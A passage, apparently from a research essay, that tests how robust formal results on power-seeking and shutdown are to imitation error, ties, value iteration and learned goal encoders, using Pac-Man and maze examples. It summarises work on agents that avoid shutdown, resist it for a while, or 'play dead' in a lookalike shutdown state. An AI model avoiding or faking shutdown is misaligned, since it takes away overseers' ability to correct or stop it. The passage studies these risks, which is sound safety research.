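The ratio is much more fragile than the majority. To keep a ratio of $m$ to one, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, the network can afford a disagreement rate of at most

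$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{m}{m+1} \;=\; \frac{n-m}{(n+1)(m+1)}.$$

For $n = 99$, a ratio of 9 allows 9% disagreement, while a ratio of 49 allows only 1%. Citing the very large values of $n$ that the theorem produces for complex environments therefore relies on the network making almost no mistakes of the relevant kind. Claiming only that most goals lead to $B$ requires much less accuracy.

Only mistakes of that kind reduce the majority for $B$. A robot that misses its target but ends up at another open position still agrees with the ideal rule about $A$ and $B$. If the ideal rule would send the robot into the pit but the network doesn't, the disagreement adds to the majority.

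### Small errors and near-ties

Let $p$ be the ideal rule's choice probabilities and $q$ the network's. The margin of a goal $\theta$ is $p(B \mid \theta) - p(A \mid \theta)$, which is positive when the ideal rule is more likely to choose $B$. Suppose the network's probability of ending up in $A$ differs from the ideal rule's by at most $\varepsilon$, and likewise for $B$. Replacing $p$ with $q$ then changes the margin by at most $2\varepsilon$, because the worst case raises one probability and lowers the other. So the network keeps the ideal rule's preference at every goal whose margin is larger than $2\varepsilon$ in absolute value, and $\eta$ is at most the share of the orbit with margins of $2\varepsilon$ or less in absolute value.

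Turner and Tadepalli tabulate four decision rules on the Pac-Man orbit of (10, 5, 0), and their table is enough to calculate how much error each rule can tolerate.

| Rule | Goals favouring fruit / tied / favouring ghost | Smallest margin | Error $\varepsilon$ below which no preference changes | Average probability of a fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 / 0 / 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Minimizer | 4 / 0 / 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
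| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 4 / 0 / 2 | 0.987 | 0.493 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 / 4 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

A network that imitates the maximizer or the Boltzmann rule can be wrong by more than 40 percentage points at every goal and still have the same majority. The satisficer, which accepts any outcome worth at least 3, has no such margin, because under four of the six goals it chooses between the ghost and one fruit with equal probability. A note below the paper's tables gives the share of goals that strictly favour a fruit as two thirds for all four rules, but in the satisficer's table only two of the six goals do, and the other four are ties.

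The theorem counts only strict preferences, so the ties don't affect its conclusion. But a trained network will almost never produce exactly 50%. If it imitates the satisficer but chooses the ghost 51% of the time under the four tied goals, the count becomes four to two for the ghost. An error of one percentage point turns a majority that satisfied the theorem for every $n$ into one that fails it for $n = 1$.

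This is partly an effect of having three outcomes. Suppose there are 100 outcomes, $A$ contains one of them, and every goal in the orbit makes exactly two outcomes acceptable. The satisficer then ties under only 2% of the goals, where the outcome in $A$ is one of the two, and chooses $B$ with certainty under the other 98%. If every tie tilts towards $A$, the ratio is still 49 to one. In general, an orbit can lose all its ties and keep a ratio of $n$ as long as

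$$|O_B| \;\ge\; n\,\big(|O_A| + |O_{\text{tied}}|\big).$$

The direction in which the ties tilt depends on where the network ends up when it goes wrong. Suppose the imitation satisficer picks one of the three outcomes at random in a tenth of its runs. Two of the three are fruits, so every tie tilts slightly towards fruit, and the network is more likely to end up with fruit under all six goals. If it presses random buttons in those runs instead, the ghost will probably catch Pac-Man, and the ties tilt towards the ghost. A robot that is unlikely to press its shutdown switch by accident is more like the random-outcome case, since its mistakes leave it running.

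The limit on $\varepsilon$ has to hold at every goal, but the average error is easier to estimate. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the average over the orbit of the larger of the two errors, and let $\mu$ be the smallest absolute margin. A preference can change only at a goal where the error is at least $\mu/2$. If more than a share $2\bar\varepsilon/\mu$ of the orbit had errors that large, the average would exceed $\bar\varepsilon$, so $\eta \le 2\bar\varepsilon/\mu$. For the Pac-Man maximizer, with $\mu = 1$ and $n = 2$, a strict majority still holds if the average error is below $1/12$. For a maximizer with $n = 99$, the limit is 0.245. For the satisficer, the bound is uninformative because $\mu = 0$.

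### Adding up probabilities instead of counting goals

All four rules in the table choose a fruit with the same average probability, and the tilt that reversed the satisficer's count barely changes its average. When the satisficer chooses the ghost 51% of the time under the tied goals, its average probability of choosing a fruit falls from 66.7% to 66%. That average stays above one half as long as the average error is below one sixth.

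This works for any rule that satisfies the relabelling condition exactly. Suppose that all rearrangements of the goal are allowed, that $A$ and $B$ cover every outcome, and that the copies $B_1, \dots, B_n$ of $A$ inside $B$ do not overlap. Add up the probability of $A$ over a whole orbit. By the relabelling condition,

$$\sum_\theta p(A \mid \theta) = \sum_\theta p(B_i \mid \phi_i\cdot\theta) = \sum_\theta p(B_i \mid \theta).$$

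The second equality holds because $\phi_i$ only changes the order in which the sum visits the goals. Adding the $n$ copies together shows that the total for $B$ is at least $n$ times the total for $A$, so the average probability of $B$ is at least $n/(n+1)$. The argument doesn't depend on which option a goal favours, so ties don't affect it. If a network's average probability of $B$ is at most $\bar\varepsilon$ below the ideal rule's, it is still at least $n/(n+1) - \bar\varepsilon$. This is the earlier bound with the share of wrong answers replaced by an average error.

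One can also leave out the ideal rule. Let $s$ be the network's average shortfall in reaching the copies, meaning that for each $i$ the average of $q(A \mid \theta) - q(B_i \mid \phi_i\cdot\theta)$ over the orbit is at most $s$. If $b$ is the network's average probability of $B$, then its average probability of $A$ is $1-b$, each copy has an average probability of at least $1-b-s$, and so

$$b \;\ge\; n(1-b-s), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b \;\ge\; \frac{n(1-s)}{n+1}.$$

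The average stays above one half as long as $s$ is below $(n-1)/(2n)$, which is 25 percentage points for $n = 2$ and 49.5 for $n = 99$.

Counting goals and averaging over them can give opposite answers. The hypothetical network reached the ghost 95% of the time, the cherry 60% and the apple 55%, with every miss on a fruit ending at the ghost. It is more likely to reach a fruit than the ghost under four of its six goals, so it satisfies the majority conclusion with $n = 2$. But its average probability of ending at the ghost is $(0.95 + 0.40 + 0.45)/3 = 60\%$, so Pac-Man will probably die in a single run with a goal drawn at random from the orbit. The average seems more useful for predicting what deployed agents will do, but the theorem uses the count.

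A forum user with the name paulom, who wrote *Natural Abstraction*, had already proposed summing over orbits in a comment on the 2022 results. The motive was a different flaw in the counting. Suppose an agent has three options and its goal's orbit has three members, with these choice probabilities (the comment gives them as scores, which are six times as large):

| Option | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
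|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Y | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Z | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

X is more likely than Y under two of the three goals, Y is more likely than Z under two, and Z is more likely than X under two. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, as majority votes among three candidates sometimes do, so it's risky to read "most goals favour $B$ over $A$" as a ranking of options. The sums over the orbit can't form a cycle because they are ordinary numbers, and here they are equal for all three options.

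Scalar-retargetability, a stronger condition in the proposal, requires that if a goal favours $A$ by some margin, the permuted goal favours $B$ by at least the same margin. Each goal that favours $A$ then has its own permuted goal to offset it, so the total probability of $B$ over the orbit is at least that of $A$. If the permuted goals fall short of the required margin by up to $\tau$, the total for $B$ can fall below the total for $A$ by at most $\tau$ for each goal that favours $A$. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as $\tau$ grows.

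The comment suggests that $n$ such permutations, with no collisions, would make the total for $B$ at least $n$ times the total for $A$. This is true for rules that always choose with certainty. In general, the factor of $n$ applies only to the margins, so the summed margins in favor of $B$ are at least $n$ times the summed margins in favor of $A$. Suppose one goal leads to $A$ with probability 0.51 and its two retargeted versions each lead to $B$ with probability 0.51. Every margin is 0.02 and $n$ is 2, but the totals are 1.51 for $B$ and 1.49 for $A$. A two-to-one ratio of totals requires something closer to the relabelling condition.

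To match the original theorem, the proposed definition also leaves tied goals out of the sums, which brings back the sudden jump for the satisficer. Without the four tied goals, the totals are 2 for fruit and 0 for the ghost, which satisfies any $n$. After a slight tilt those goals re-enter the sums, and the ratio drops to just under 2. With the ties included, the ratio is 2 before the tilt and just under 2 after it. The case for including ties, which the comment mentions, is strong for a trained network.

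### Rules that converge to a retargetable rule

These bounds let us test a conjecture by Turner and Tadepalli. Suppose rules $p_1, p_2, \dots$ converge goal by goal to a limit rule $p$ that satisfies the majority conclusion. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, the later rules also satisfy the conclusion with the same $n$.

Without further conditions, a rule can satisfy the majority conclusion while rules arbitrarily close to it do not, because of ties. Let $p$ be the satisficer, and let $p_t$ be the same rule except that it chooses the ghost with probability $1/2 + 1/t$ under the four tied goals, for $t > 2$. As $t$ grows, the probabilities converge to those of $p$, which satisfies the conclusion for every $n$. But each $p_t$ favours the ghost under four goals and a fruit under two, so it fails the conclusion even for $n = 1$.

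One might suspect that only an artificial sequence behaves like this, but the same thing can happen in the paper's own example. Value iteration is an algorithm that starts with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the state's reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Suppose Pac-Man can stay forever at whichever outcome he picks, collecting its reward $r$ at every step. After $t$ updates, the estimated value of that outcome is

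$$r\,\frac{1-\gamma^t}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^t\,V_0,$$

where $V_0$ is the initial guess. The paper expects the influence of the initial guesses to wash out over time, and the second term does shrink towards zero. Now take the goal (10, 10, 0) and its two rearrangements, (10, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10), and suppose the initial guess is highest for the ghost. Under the first two goals the ghost ties with a fruit in the limit, but at every finite $t$ it is ahead by a tiny amount. So once the rewards outweigh the initial guesses, the algorithm favours the ghost two to one, however long it runs. If the initial guesses are random and we average over them, the ties remain ties and the problem goes away, but a particular run has particular guesses.

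If there are no ties, the conjecture holds on each orbit. An orbit is finite, so its smallest margin $\mu$ is positive. The rules converge at each goal in the orbit, so there is some $T$ after which every error is below $\mu/2$. After $T$, every preference matches the limit rule's, so the counts are identical.

The conjecture, however, asks for a single $T$ that works for every orbit. There are infinitely many orbits, and the required $T$ may grow without limit from one to the next. In the value-iteration example, ruling out ties isn't enough. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an initial guess for the ghost that is 1 higher than for either fruit, the algorithm picks the ghost whenever the fruits' rewards exceed the ghost's by less than

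$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t}{1-\gamma^t}.$$

At any $t$, some goals have three values so close together that the algorithm goes to the ghost under all six rearrangements. If we only consider goals whose values differ by at least 0.01, 23 updates are enough for all of them.

For a single $T$ to work everywhere, it suffices that the limit rule's margins all exceed some positive number $\mu$ and that the largest error over all goals shrinks to zero. Neither condition is enough alone. The maximizer has a margin of 1 under every goal without ties, but value iteration still fails somewhere at every $t$ because its largest error over all goals does not shrink to zero. If the margins get arbitrarily close to zero, the preferences with the smallest margins can still be reversed even when the largest error does shrink to zero.

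None of this requires optimality, and it also applies to a trained network, which is a single rule with a fixed error. That error must be small compared with the margins of the rule the network approximates. Longer training helps only if it reduces the error at goals where those margins are small.

### Whether shutting down survives small changes

The same question arises in reverse for an agent that does shut down. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) keep the agent's goal or policy fixed, change the environment slightly, and ask whether the agent still shuts down. They work with Markov decision processes with a set of safe states, such as shutdown, that the agent can never leave.

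Their results for goal-directed agents concern near-optimal policies, which lose less than $\epsilon$ of the best achievable value from any state. An environment is safe in their sense if every such policy reaches a safe state within $N$ steps on average. To say when two environments are similar, they use a bisimulation distance. Two states are close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

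$$d(s_1, s_2) = \max_a \Big\{ c_R\,\big|R_1(s_1,a) - R_2(s_2,a)\big| + c_T\, W_d\big(P_1(s_1,a), P_2(s_2,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two environments' rewards, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are their distributions over next states. $W_d$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into the other. The constants $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to 1. The distance between the environments is the largest distance from any state in either environment to the nearest state in the other.

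They prove that for every safe environment there is a threshold $\Delta$ such that any environment closer than $\Delta$ is also safe, with slightly weaker bounds. In the new environment, policies within $\epsilon/2$ of optimal reach a safe state within $N + 1$ steps on average. The theorem also requires every safe state in the new environment to be more than $\sqrt{\Delta}$ away from every other state. If $\Delta$ is 0.0001, the required gap is 0.01, which is 100 times $\Delta$. Like the margins above, the gap has to be large compared with the error.

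The theorem is false without the gap. The paper's counterexample adds a state that closely resembles shutdown, except that one of its actions gives a tiny reward and has a tiny probability of leading back to an active state. Near-optimal agents go to this state, may stay there for a very long time, and eventually return to an active one. The paper calls this "playing dead" and compares it with the behaviour of digital organisms in evolution experiments. The counterexample also redirects every path to real shutdown into the lookalike state, so no agent can reach real shutdown. It is therefore a clearer example of a shutdown mechanism that fails almost undetectably than of an agent that chooses to deceive.

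The other theorem covers a fixed policy that need not be optimal for anything, which is closer to a trained network. Gunter and colleagues have language models in mind. A state is the model's internal vector for its input, possibly with facts about the world that the model cannot see, and an action is the next token. They assume that the policy's output changes at a bounded rate $b$ as the vector moves. The environment changes when the vectors shift a little or the probabilities of what happens next change a little, and the size of the change is

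$$\lVert\delta\mathcal{M}\rVert = \tfrac12\,|S|\,b\,\lVert\delta S\rVert + \lVert\delta T\rVert,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $\lVert\delta S\rVert$ the total shift in the vectors and $\lVert\delta T\rVert$ the total change in the transition probabilities. For small enough changes, the probability that the agent eventually shuts down falls by less than

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big)\,|S_{\text{safe}}|\;\lVert\delta\mathcal{M}\rVert.$$

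The number $\lambda$ measures how slowly runs reach a safe state. If about a tenth of the unfinished runs end at each step, $\lambda$ is about 0.9, and with a single safe state the factor in front of $\lVert\delta\mathcal{M}\rVert$ is 110. If only a hundredth end, the factor is 10,100, and a change of size 0.0001 pushes the bound above 1, where it rules out nothing. The size of the change also depends on the number of states, which is enormous for a language model. The paper acknowledges that its bounds are not very strong and that the changes they permit may be too small to matter in practice. It also says the problem is likely to worsen with capability, because a more capable model will represent test inputs and real ones more differently, which moves the vectors further apart.

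The shutdown probability can rise suddenly, however. If every action in an environment acquires a one-in-a-million chance of triggering shutdown, an agent that would have run forever will now shut down eventually, after a million steps on average. Gunter and colleagues don't regard this as real safety, and they point out that such an agent may resist shutdown for a while first. The effect on the majority conclusion depends on how one defines $B$. If $B$ means staying active forever, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can move every outcome in $B$ to $A$, but if it means being active after 1,000 steps, the one-in-a-million chance moves only about 0.1% of the probability.

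These theorems compare environments for a given reward function or policy, so they don't limit how many goals in an orbit may switch from favouring one set of actions to favouring the other. But the assumption about bounded rates of change carries over to a goal-conditioned policy whose input includes the goal's embedding. If the embedding moves by a distance $r$, the action probabilities change by at most $br$ in total, and so does the margin between two sets of actions. Small errors in the embedding therefore have only small effects on the choice, but switching a network from favouring $A$ by a margin of 0.9 to favouring $B$ requires moving the embedding by more than $0.9/b$. If the goal encoder places a goal and its retargeted version closer together than that, the retargeting fails.

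## How learned goal encoders distort goals

A policy with a goal encoder receives only the goal's embedding, so it behaves the same way for two goals with the same embedding, however different their values are. The embedding depends on how researchers trained the encoder, and most have trained encoders for goals of reaching a single state. The theorem concerns goals that assign a value to every outcome, and an encoder that separates single-state goals perfectly can still lose most of the information in those values.

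### What training makes an encoder keep

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) represents the state and the goal as separate vectors. It arranges the best achievable values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, approximates the table by products of short vectors, and trains one network to produce the state vectors and another to produce the goal vectors. In a gridworld of four rooms, when each vector had three numbers, one number seemed to separate corners from interiors and the other two seemed to identify the room. As the vectors grew longer, the agent's behaviour soon became optimal, while the predicted values kept improving. So an encoder can discard a good deal of information without changing what the agent does, at least when every goal is a single cell.

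Contrastive training produced the maze robot's encoder. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that the inner product of two such learned vectors corresponds to a value function for reaching the goal. In the version that Swaminathan and colleagues use, the score of a state $s$ and action $a$ for a goal $g$ is the negative distance between their embeddings, $f(s,a,g) = -\lVert\phi(s,a)-\psi(g)\rVert$. For each goal $g_i$ in a batch, training minimizes

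$$-\log\frac{\exp f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}{\sum_j \exp f(s_j,a_j,g_i)},$$

where $(s_i,a_i)$ is the pair that really came before $g_i$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best score is $\log\big[p(s,a\mid g)/p(s,a)\big]$ plus a term that depends only on $g$. If the data reaches two goals from the same places in the same proportions, nothing in this loss pushes their embeddings apart.

The distances therefore depend on where the agent has been. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent pursuing one fixed goal. The embeddings of its most-visited states moved away from the goal's embedding, which drew the agent towards new states. It never entered a region whose embedding started out far from the goal's, whereas an agent trained on many goals sometimes did. Avoiding that region can help or hurt the majority conclusion,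 depending on whether the region belongs to $A$ or $B$.

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, represent a goal by the list of its distances, in steps, from every state. They prove that this list contains enough information to reach every goal optimally, and that two observations of the same underlying situation, such as two camera images with different background noise, have the same list. Merging such observations is harmless here because the power-seeking theorem counts outcomes, not observations. Two different outcomes never share a list, since a state is at distance zero only from itself. The list is too long to use in practice, so they train short vectors whose inner products approximate the distances. The proofs don't cover these vectors.

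*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* trains the encoder through the policy, in contrast to the usual practice of learning it from value estimates. When Pac-Man chooses between left and right, reaching the cherry and reaching the apple may both require going right. An encoder trained only to predict the action need not distinguish the fruits at that point. It does need to distinguish them later, but most encoders compute the embedding without using the current state. *DAGR* (2026) criticizes this because the same embedding must then serve every state, whatever action that state requires, and proposes a module that adjusts the embedding to the state.

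### Encoding a whole list of values

Forward-backward representations come closest to the theorem's setting, because their encoder accepts any list of values. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train two functions without using any rewards. One gives a forward vector $F(s,a,z)$ for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues the embedding $z$. The other gives a backward vector $\beta(s')$ for each state $s'$ that the agent might visit later. (The papers call it $B$, which here already names an option set.) Their product predicts the discounted time the agent will spend in $s'$:

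$$M_z(s,a,s') = F(s,a,z)^\top \beta(s')\,\nu(s'),$$

where $\nu(s')$ is the share of the training data at $s'$. When a user supplies a reward $r(s')$ for every state, the encoder computes

$$z = \sum_{s'} r(s')\,\nu(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

and the agent takes the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. That number is the predicted time in each state multiplied by the state's reward and added up, so it is the value of the action. If the factorization is exact, the resulting policy is optimal for any reward.

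*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) describes the backward part as a projection from reward vectors to a $d$-dimensional embedding. In other words, it is a linear encoder, which gives each outcome $i$ a fixed column $v_i$ and maps a goal with values $r_i$ to $z = \sum_i r_i v_i$. Swapping the values of outcomes $i$ and $j$ moves the embedding by

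$$(r_i - r_j)\,(v_j - v_i).$$

If the two values differ, the swap leaves the embedding unchanged exactly when $v_i = v_j$. Suppose the pit in the maze with 100 positions shares its column with nine other positions. The commands for these ten positions then have the same embedding, so the robot behaves the same way under all ten. If it walks into the pit, the ratio in favour of $B$ falls from 99 to 9.

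A swap is invisible only if two individual columns are equal, and an encoder with few dimensions need not have any equal columns. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, the error in the predicted optimal value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Practical encoders have far fewer, so many different goals share each embedding. Their columns can still all be different, because even two dimensions have room for any number of different columns.

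An example from Touati and Ollivier shows the difference. A robot on a ring of 100 positions can step either way or stay put, and position $i$ has the column $(\cos 2\pi i/100,\ \sin 2\pi i/100)$. These two numbers are enough for the robot to walk optimally to any single target. If positions 0 and 40 have value 1 and every other position has value 0, their columns add up to a vector that points at position 20, so the robot walks there and stops, even though position 20 has value 0. If the pit is at position 20, the robot ends up in $A$ even though only outcomes in $B$ have value under its goal.

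The majority conclusion still holds with this encoder. If the two targets move around the ring together, the stopping point moves with them, so the robot stops in the wrong place for all 100 rotations of the goal but avoids the pit in 99 of them.

According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the embeddings usually lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. Rescaling them to that length is harmless if the encoder is exact, because multiplying a goal by a positive number doesn't change the best choice. If the encoder is poor, rescaling can hide the fact that a goal's values almost cancel in the sum, as they would with two targets on nearly opposite sides of the ring. The small remainder is stretched to the same length as any other embedding, so the policy treats it as an ordinary command.

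### Outcomes that the training data rarely contains

In an exact representation, rarely visited states count fully, even though the formula for $z$ multiplies each state's backward vector by $\nu(s')$. The product $F^\top\beta$ equals the predicted time divided by $\nu(s')$, so the backward vectors of rare states are larger and the factor cancels. For a goal with a single target, the factor does not matter at all, because it only rescales the reward, as Touati and Ollivier note.

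For a trained encoder and a goal with many values, the suspicion is partly right. The training adds a penalty that keeps the backward vectors roughly orthonormal over the data, $\sum_{s}\nu(s)\,\beta(s)\beta(s)^\top = I$. No single term of this sum can exceed the total, so $\nu(s)\lVert\beta(s)\rVert^2 \le 1$, and the length of the state's column is

$$\nu(s)\,\lVert\beta(s)\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\nu(s)}.$$

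A state's column can be up to 0.5 long if the state makes up a quarter of the data, but only up to 0.01 if it makes up one ten-thousandth. A state that never occurs in the data has no column. An exact forward vector would compensate for a short column, but a trained network has to learn to do so from very few examples.

Shutdown could easily be missing from the data, since people collecting examples of useful behaviour have little reason to include switched-off robots. Suppose the ghost never occurs in Pac-Man's data. The agent then acts as if the ghost were worth 0, whatever value the goal gives it. Under all six rearrangements of (10, 5, 0), at least one fruit is worth more than 0, so the agent always goes for a fruit. If the values are instead costs, such as (−1, −6, −11), the agent treats the ghost as better than both fruits under every rearrangement and always goes to the ghost. The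 second goal is the first with 11 subtracted from each value, which should make no difference to a maximizer. Zheng and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves exact forward vectors unchanged, and they test whether the same is true of trained ones. In small experiments, a simplified method that learns the vectors for one fixed policy converged to errors 100,000 times smaller than the standard method's.

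### Blurred Pac-Man

Suppose now that the encoder represents the ghost correctly but merges cherry and apple. Touati and Ollivier prove what an agent with limited backward vectors does, provided that its forward vectors are as good as possible. It behaves optimally for a different reward, the closest one that the backward vectors can express, where "closest" weights each state by its share of the data. If the vectors cannot separate the fruits, the closest reward gives both of them their weighted average. Here is the Pac-Man orbit from Turner and Tadepalli for an agent that compares the ghost's value with this average:

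| Goal (ghost, cherry, apple) | Sharp encoder | Average, fruits equally common | Choice | Average, cherry nine times as common | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | ghost | 2.5 | ghost | 4.5 | ghost |
| 5, 10, 0 | fruit | 5 | tie | 9 | fruit |
| 0, 5, 10 | fruit | 7.5 | fruit | 5.5 | fruit |
| 10, 0, 5 | ghost | 2.5 | ghost | 0.5 | ghost |
| 0, 10, 5 | fruit | 7.5 | fruit | 9.5 | fruit |
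| 5, 0, 10 | fruit | 5 | tie | 1 | ghost |

Fruit no longer has a four-to-two majority. If the fruits are equally common, there are two choices each way and two ties. If they are not, the split is three to three. In the equal case, two of the four retargetings fail because they lead to ties. With $n = 2$ and $\delta = 1/2$, the counting bound gives a ratio of one to one, which is the actual ratio.

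The ties occur because the middle value, 5, is the average of 10 and 0. If the fruits are equally common and the values are (10, 4, 0), the blurred agent goes for fruit under four of the six goals, like the sharp agent. With (10, 6, 0), it goes to the ghost under four of the six. A small change in one value can therefore reverse the majority, although under the theorem, the majority should be the same for every orbit.

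### Merging many outcomes

$B$ has an advantage over $A$ because the agent can pick the best of many outcomes, and averaging removes that advantage. Let $A$ contain one outcome and $B$ contain $N$, and draw all $N+1$ values independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric about its midpoint. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so a sharp agent chooses $B$ with probability $N/(N+1)$. If the encoder merges all of $B$, the agent compares $A$'s value with an average of $B$'s values. The difference between the two is symmetric about zero, so the agent chooses $B$ with probability 1/2, for any $N$ and any weights in the average. For $N = 99$, merging lowers the ratio of the probability of choosing $B$ to that of choosing $A$ from 99 to 1, so any further error that favors $A$ could make $A$ the more likely choice.

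Partial merging lies in between. In the table, $B$ has 100 outcomes, values are drawn from a normal distribution, and the encoder averages $B$'s outcomes in groups of equal size. The agent picks the best group unless $A$ is better.

| Outcomes per group | Groups | Chance that the agent chooses $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99% |
| 4 | 25 | 83% |
| 10 | 10 | 68% |
| 20 | 5 | 60% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% |

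Even fairly coarse merging leaves a majority. But the ratio falls from 100 to about 5 with groups of only four outcomes, so a blurred encoder loses large values of $n$ first.

The symmetry assumption matters a great deal. If a goal gives one position the value 1 and every other position 0, the merged average of $B$ is $1/N$ when the target is in $B$, while $A$ gets 0. The blurred agent therefore chooses $B$ under $N$ of the $N+1$ rearrangements, as a sharp maximizer would. A goal such as "anywhere but position 7" gives one position 0 and all the others 1. When the forbidden position is in $B$, the average of $B$ is $(N-1)/N$, slightly below $A$'s value of 1, so the agent chooses $A$ under $N$ of the $N+1$ rearrangements. A sharp maximizer would be indifferent under those $N$ goals, so the blur turns ties into a majority of $N$ to one for shutdown.

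Merging values does no harm if the encoder keeps the highest one instead of their average. An encoder that reduced Pac-Man's goal to the ghost's value and the better fruit's value would preserve the four-to-two split exactly. Computing a maximum requires a nonlinear encoder, such as a neural network that encodes whole lists, and training that network through the policy would push it toward keeping the maximum.

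An encoder could plausibly keep $A$ sharp and blur $B$. Touati and Ollivier expect a small representation to favour patterns that persist over long periods. Suppose an agent can move freely among the active outcomes and shuts down with a small probability $h$ at each step. The pattern that is 1 at every active state and 0 at shutdown shrinks by a factor of only $1-h$ per step, whereas a difference between two neighbouring active states disappears as soon as the agent has moved between them. A small encoder should therefore keep the distinction between active and shut down and blur the distinctions among active outcomes, provided that the data contains enough shutdowns to learn from.

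### From embedding error to choice

Most encoder errors do not merge goals completely. Let $\rho$ be the distance between a goal's embedding and the correct one, and suppose the probability of ending up in any given option set changes by at most $L$ per unit of embedding distance. Then the error shifts each probability by at most $L\rho$, so the policy keeps its preference between two option sets if their probabilities under the correct embedding differ by more than $2L\rho$.

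The constant $L$ covers the whole run, not a single action. If the action probabilities at each step change by a total of at most $b$ per unit of distance, as in the analysis by Gunter and colleagues, the probability of any outcome after $T$ steps changes by at most $Tb\rho/2$. This bound grows with $T$, so it may be small for one decision but too large to be useful after 1,000.

The same limit applies to retargeting, since a swap has to move the embedding by more than $m/(2L)$ to reverse a margin of $m$. On the ring, neighbouring columns are 0.063 apart and opposite ones are 2 apart. If the swapped values differ by 1 and the margin is 0.9, a swap between opposite positions can work when $L$ is above 0.23, but a swap between neighbours needs $L$ above 7.2. When $L$ is that large, an embedding error of 0.063 could also reverse the preference by itself. Reliable retargeting therefore depends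 on whether the encoder's errors are small compared with the distance between the pit's column and the other columns.

For forward-backward agents, $L$ may be infinite. Touati and Ollivier point out that the forward vectors are not continuous in $z$. If one action earns 1 and the reward for another rises from slightly below 1 to slightly above it, the best achievable value barely changes but the agent's whole route can. Their guarantees therefore limit the value that the agent loses, not the change in its behaviour. If the average error in $F^\top\beta$ over the data is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, the agent's value is within

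$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\max|r|}{1-\gamma}$$

of the best possible. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the quantity that $F^\top\beta$ approximates averages 100. An average error of 1% of that means $\varepsilon = 1$, and with rewards between −1 and 1 the bound is 300. The best and worst possible values are only 200 apart, so the bound is empty unless training is much more accurate than that.

An agent's value loss limits its mistakes about $A$ and $B$ when the two sets differ enough in value. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best values achievable in the preferred set and in the other set. An agent that ends up in the wrong set with probability $p$ loses at least $p\Delta$. If its loss is less than $\Delta/2$, then $p$ is below one half and the agent still favors the preferred set. The disagreement rate is therefore at most the share of the orbit where $\Delta$ is at most twice the loss.

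When backward vectors are limited, Touati and Ollivier bound the agent's loss in return by $2\max|r - r_\beta|/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_\beta$ is the closest expressible reward. Suppose the Pac-Man goal is (5, 10, 0), both fruits are averaged to 5, and Pac-Man collects his outcome's reward forever. The bound is then $10/(1-\gamma)$, but the gap between the best two outcomes is only $5/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound can't guarantee that the agent picks the best one. No bound could guarantee this, because the blurred goal gives all three outcomes a reward of 5 and leaves the agent tied between them.

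### How well trained encoders separate goals

Park and colleagues compared five learned encoders with the raw goal on 13 simulated tasks, with 8 training runs for each. They trained every agent on a fixed dataset, then measured how often it reached its goal. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the tasks, the 13-task average, and one task in which the agent receives camera images.

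| Task | Raw goal | Information bottleneck | Distance-based | Contrastive | Self-predictive | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving in a medium maze | 78 | 69 | 0 | 3 | 37 | 76 |
| Robot arm moving two cubes | 35 | 33 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot dribbling a ball | 47 | 34 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 31 |
| Average of 13 tasks | 34 | 35 | 9 | 15 | 19 | 41 |
| 4×4 button puzzle from images | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

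In the point maze the state is little more than a position, yet replacing the raw goal with a contrastive embedding cut success from 78% to 3%. The encoders' 0% success rates in the puzzle probably have little to do with what they were trained to keep, since success also fell from 65% to 0 when Park and colleagues passed the raw goal image through a separate network instead of stacking it with the image of the current state. They suggest conditioning the encoder on the current state, as DAGR later did.

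These scores do not show whether an encoder merges goals or only arranges them awkwardly. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, partly separate these possibilities. They computed exact distance-based embeddings for deterministic mazes, corrupted their geometry step by step, and trained the same two algorithms on each version. Large changes in the quality of the goal embedding made almost no difference to success, but the same interventions on the representation of the agent's current state more than doubled it.

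This fits an argument by Touati and Ollivier, who show that optimal policies for reaching single targets exist whenever each target has its own embedding, however the embeddings are arranged, but could not show that training finds such policies. It also suggests another reading of an experiment by Park and colleagues on a small button puzzle, where distance-based vectors that lost no information performed much better than the raw board. They used those vectors for the current state as well as the goal, so the gain may have come from how the state was represented.

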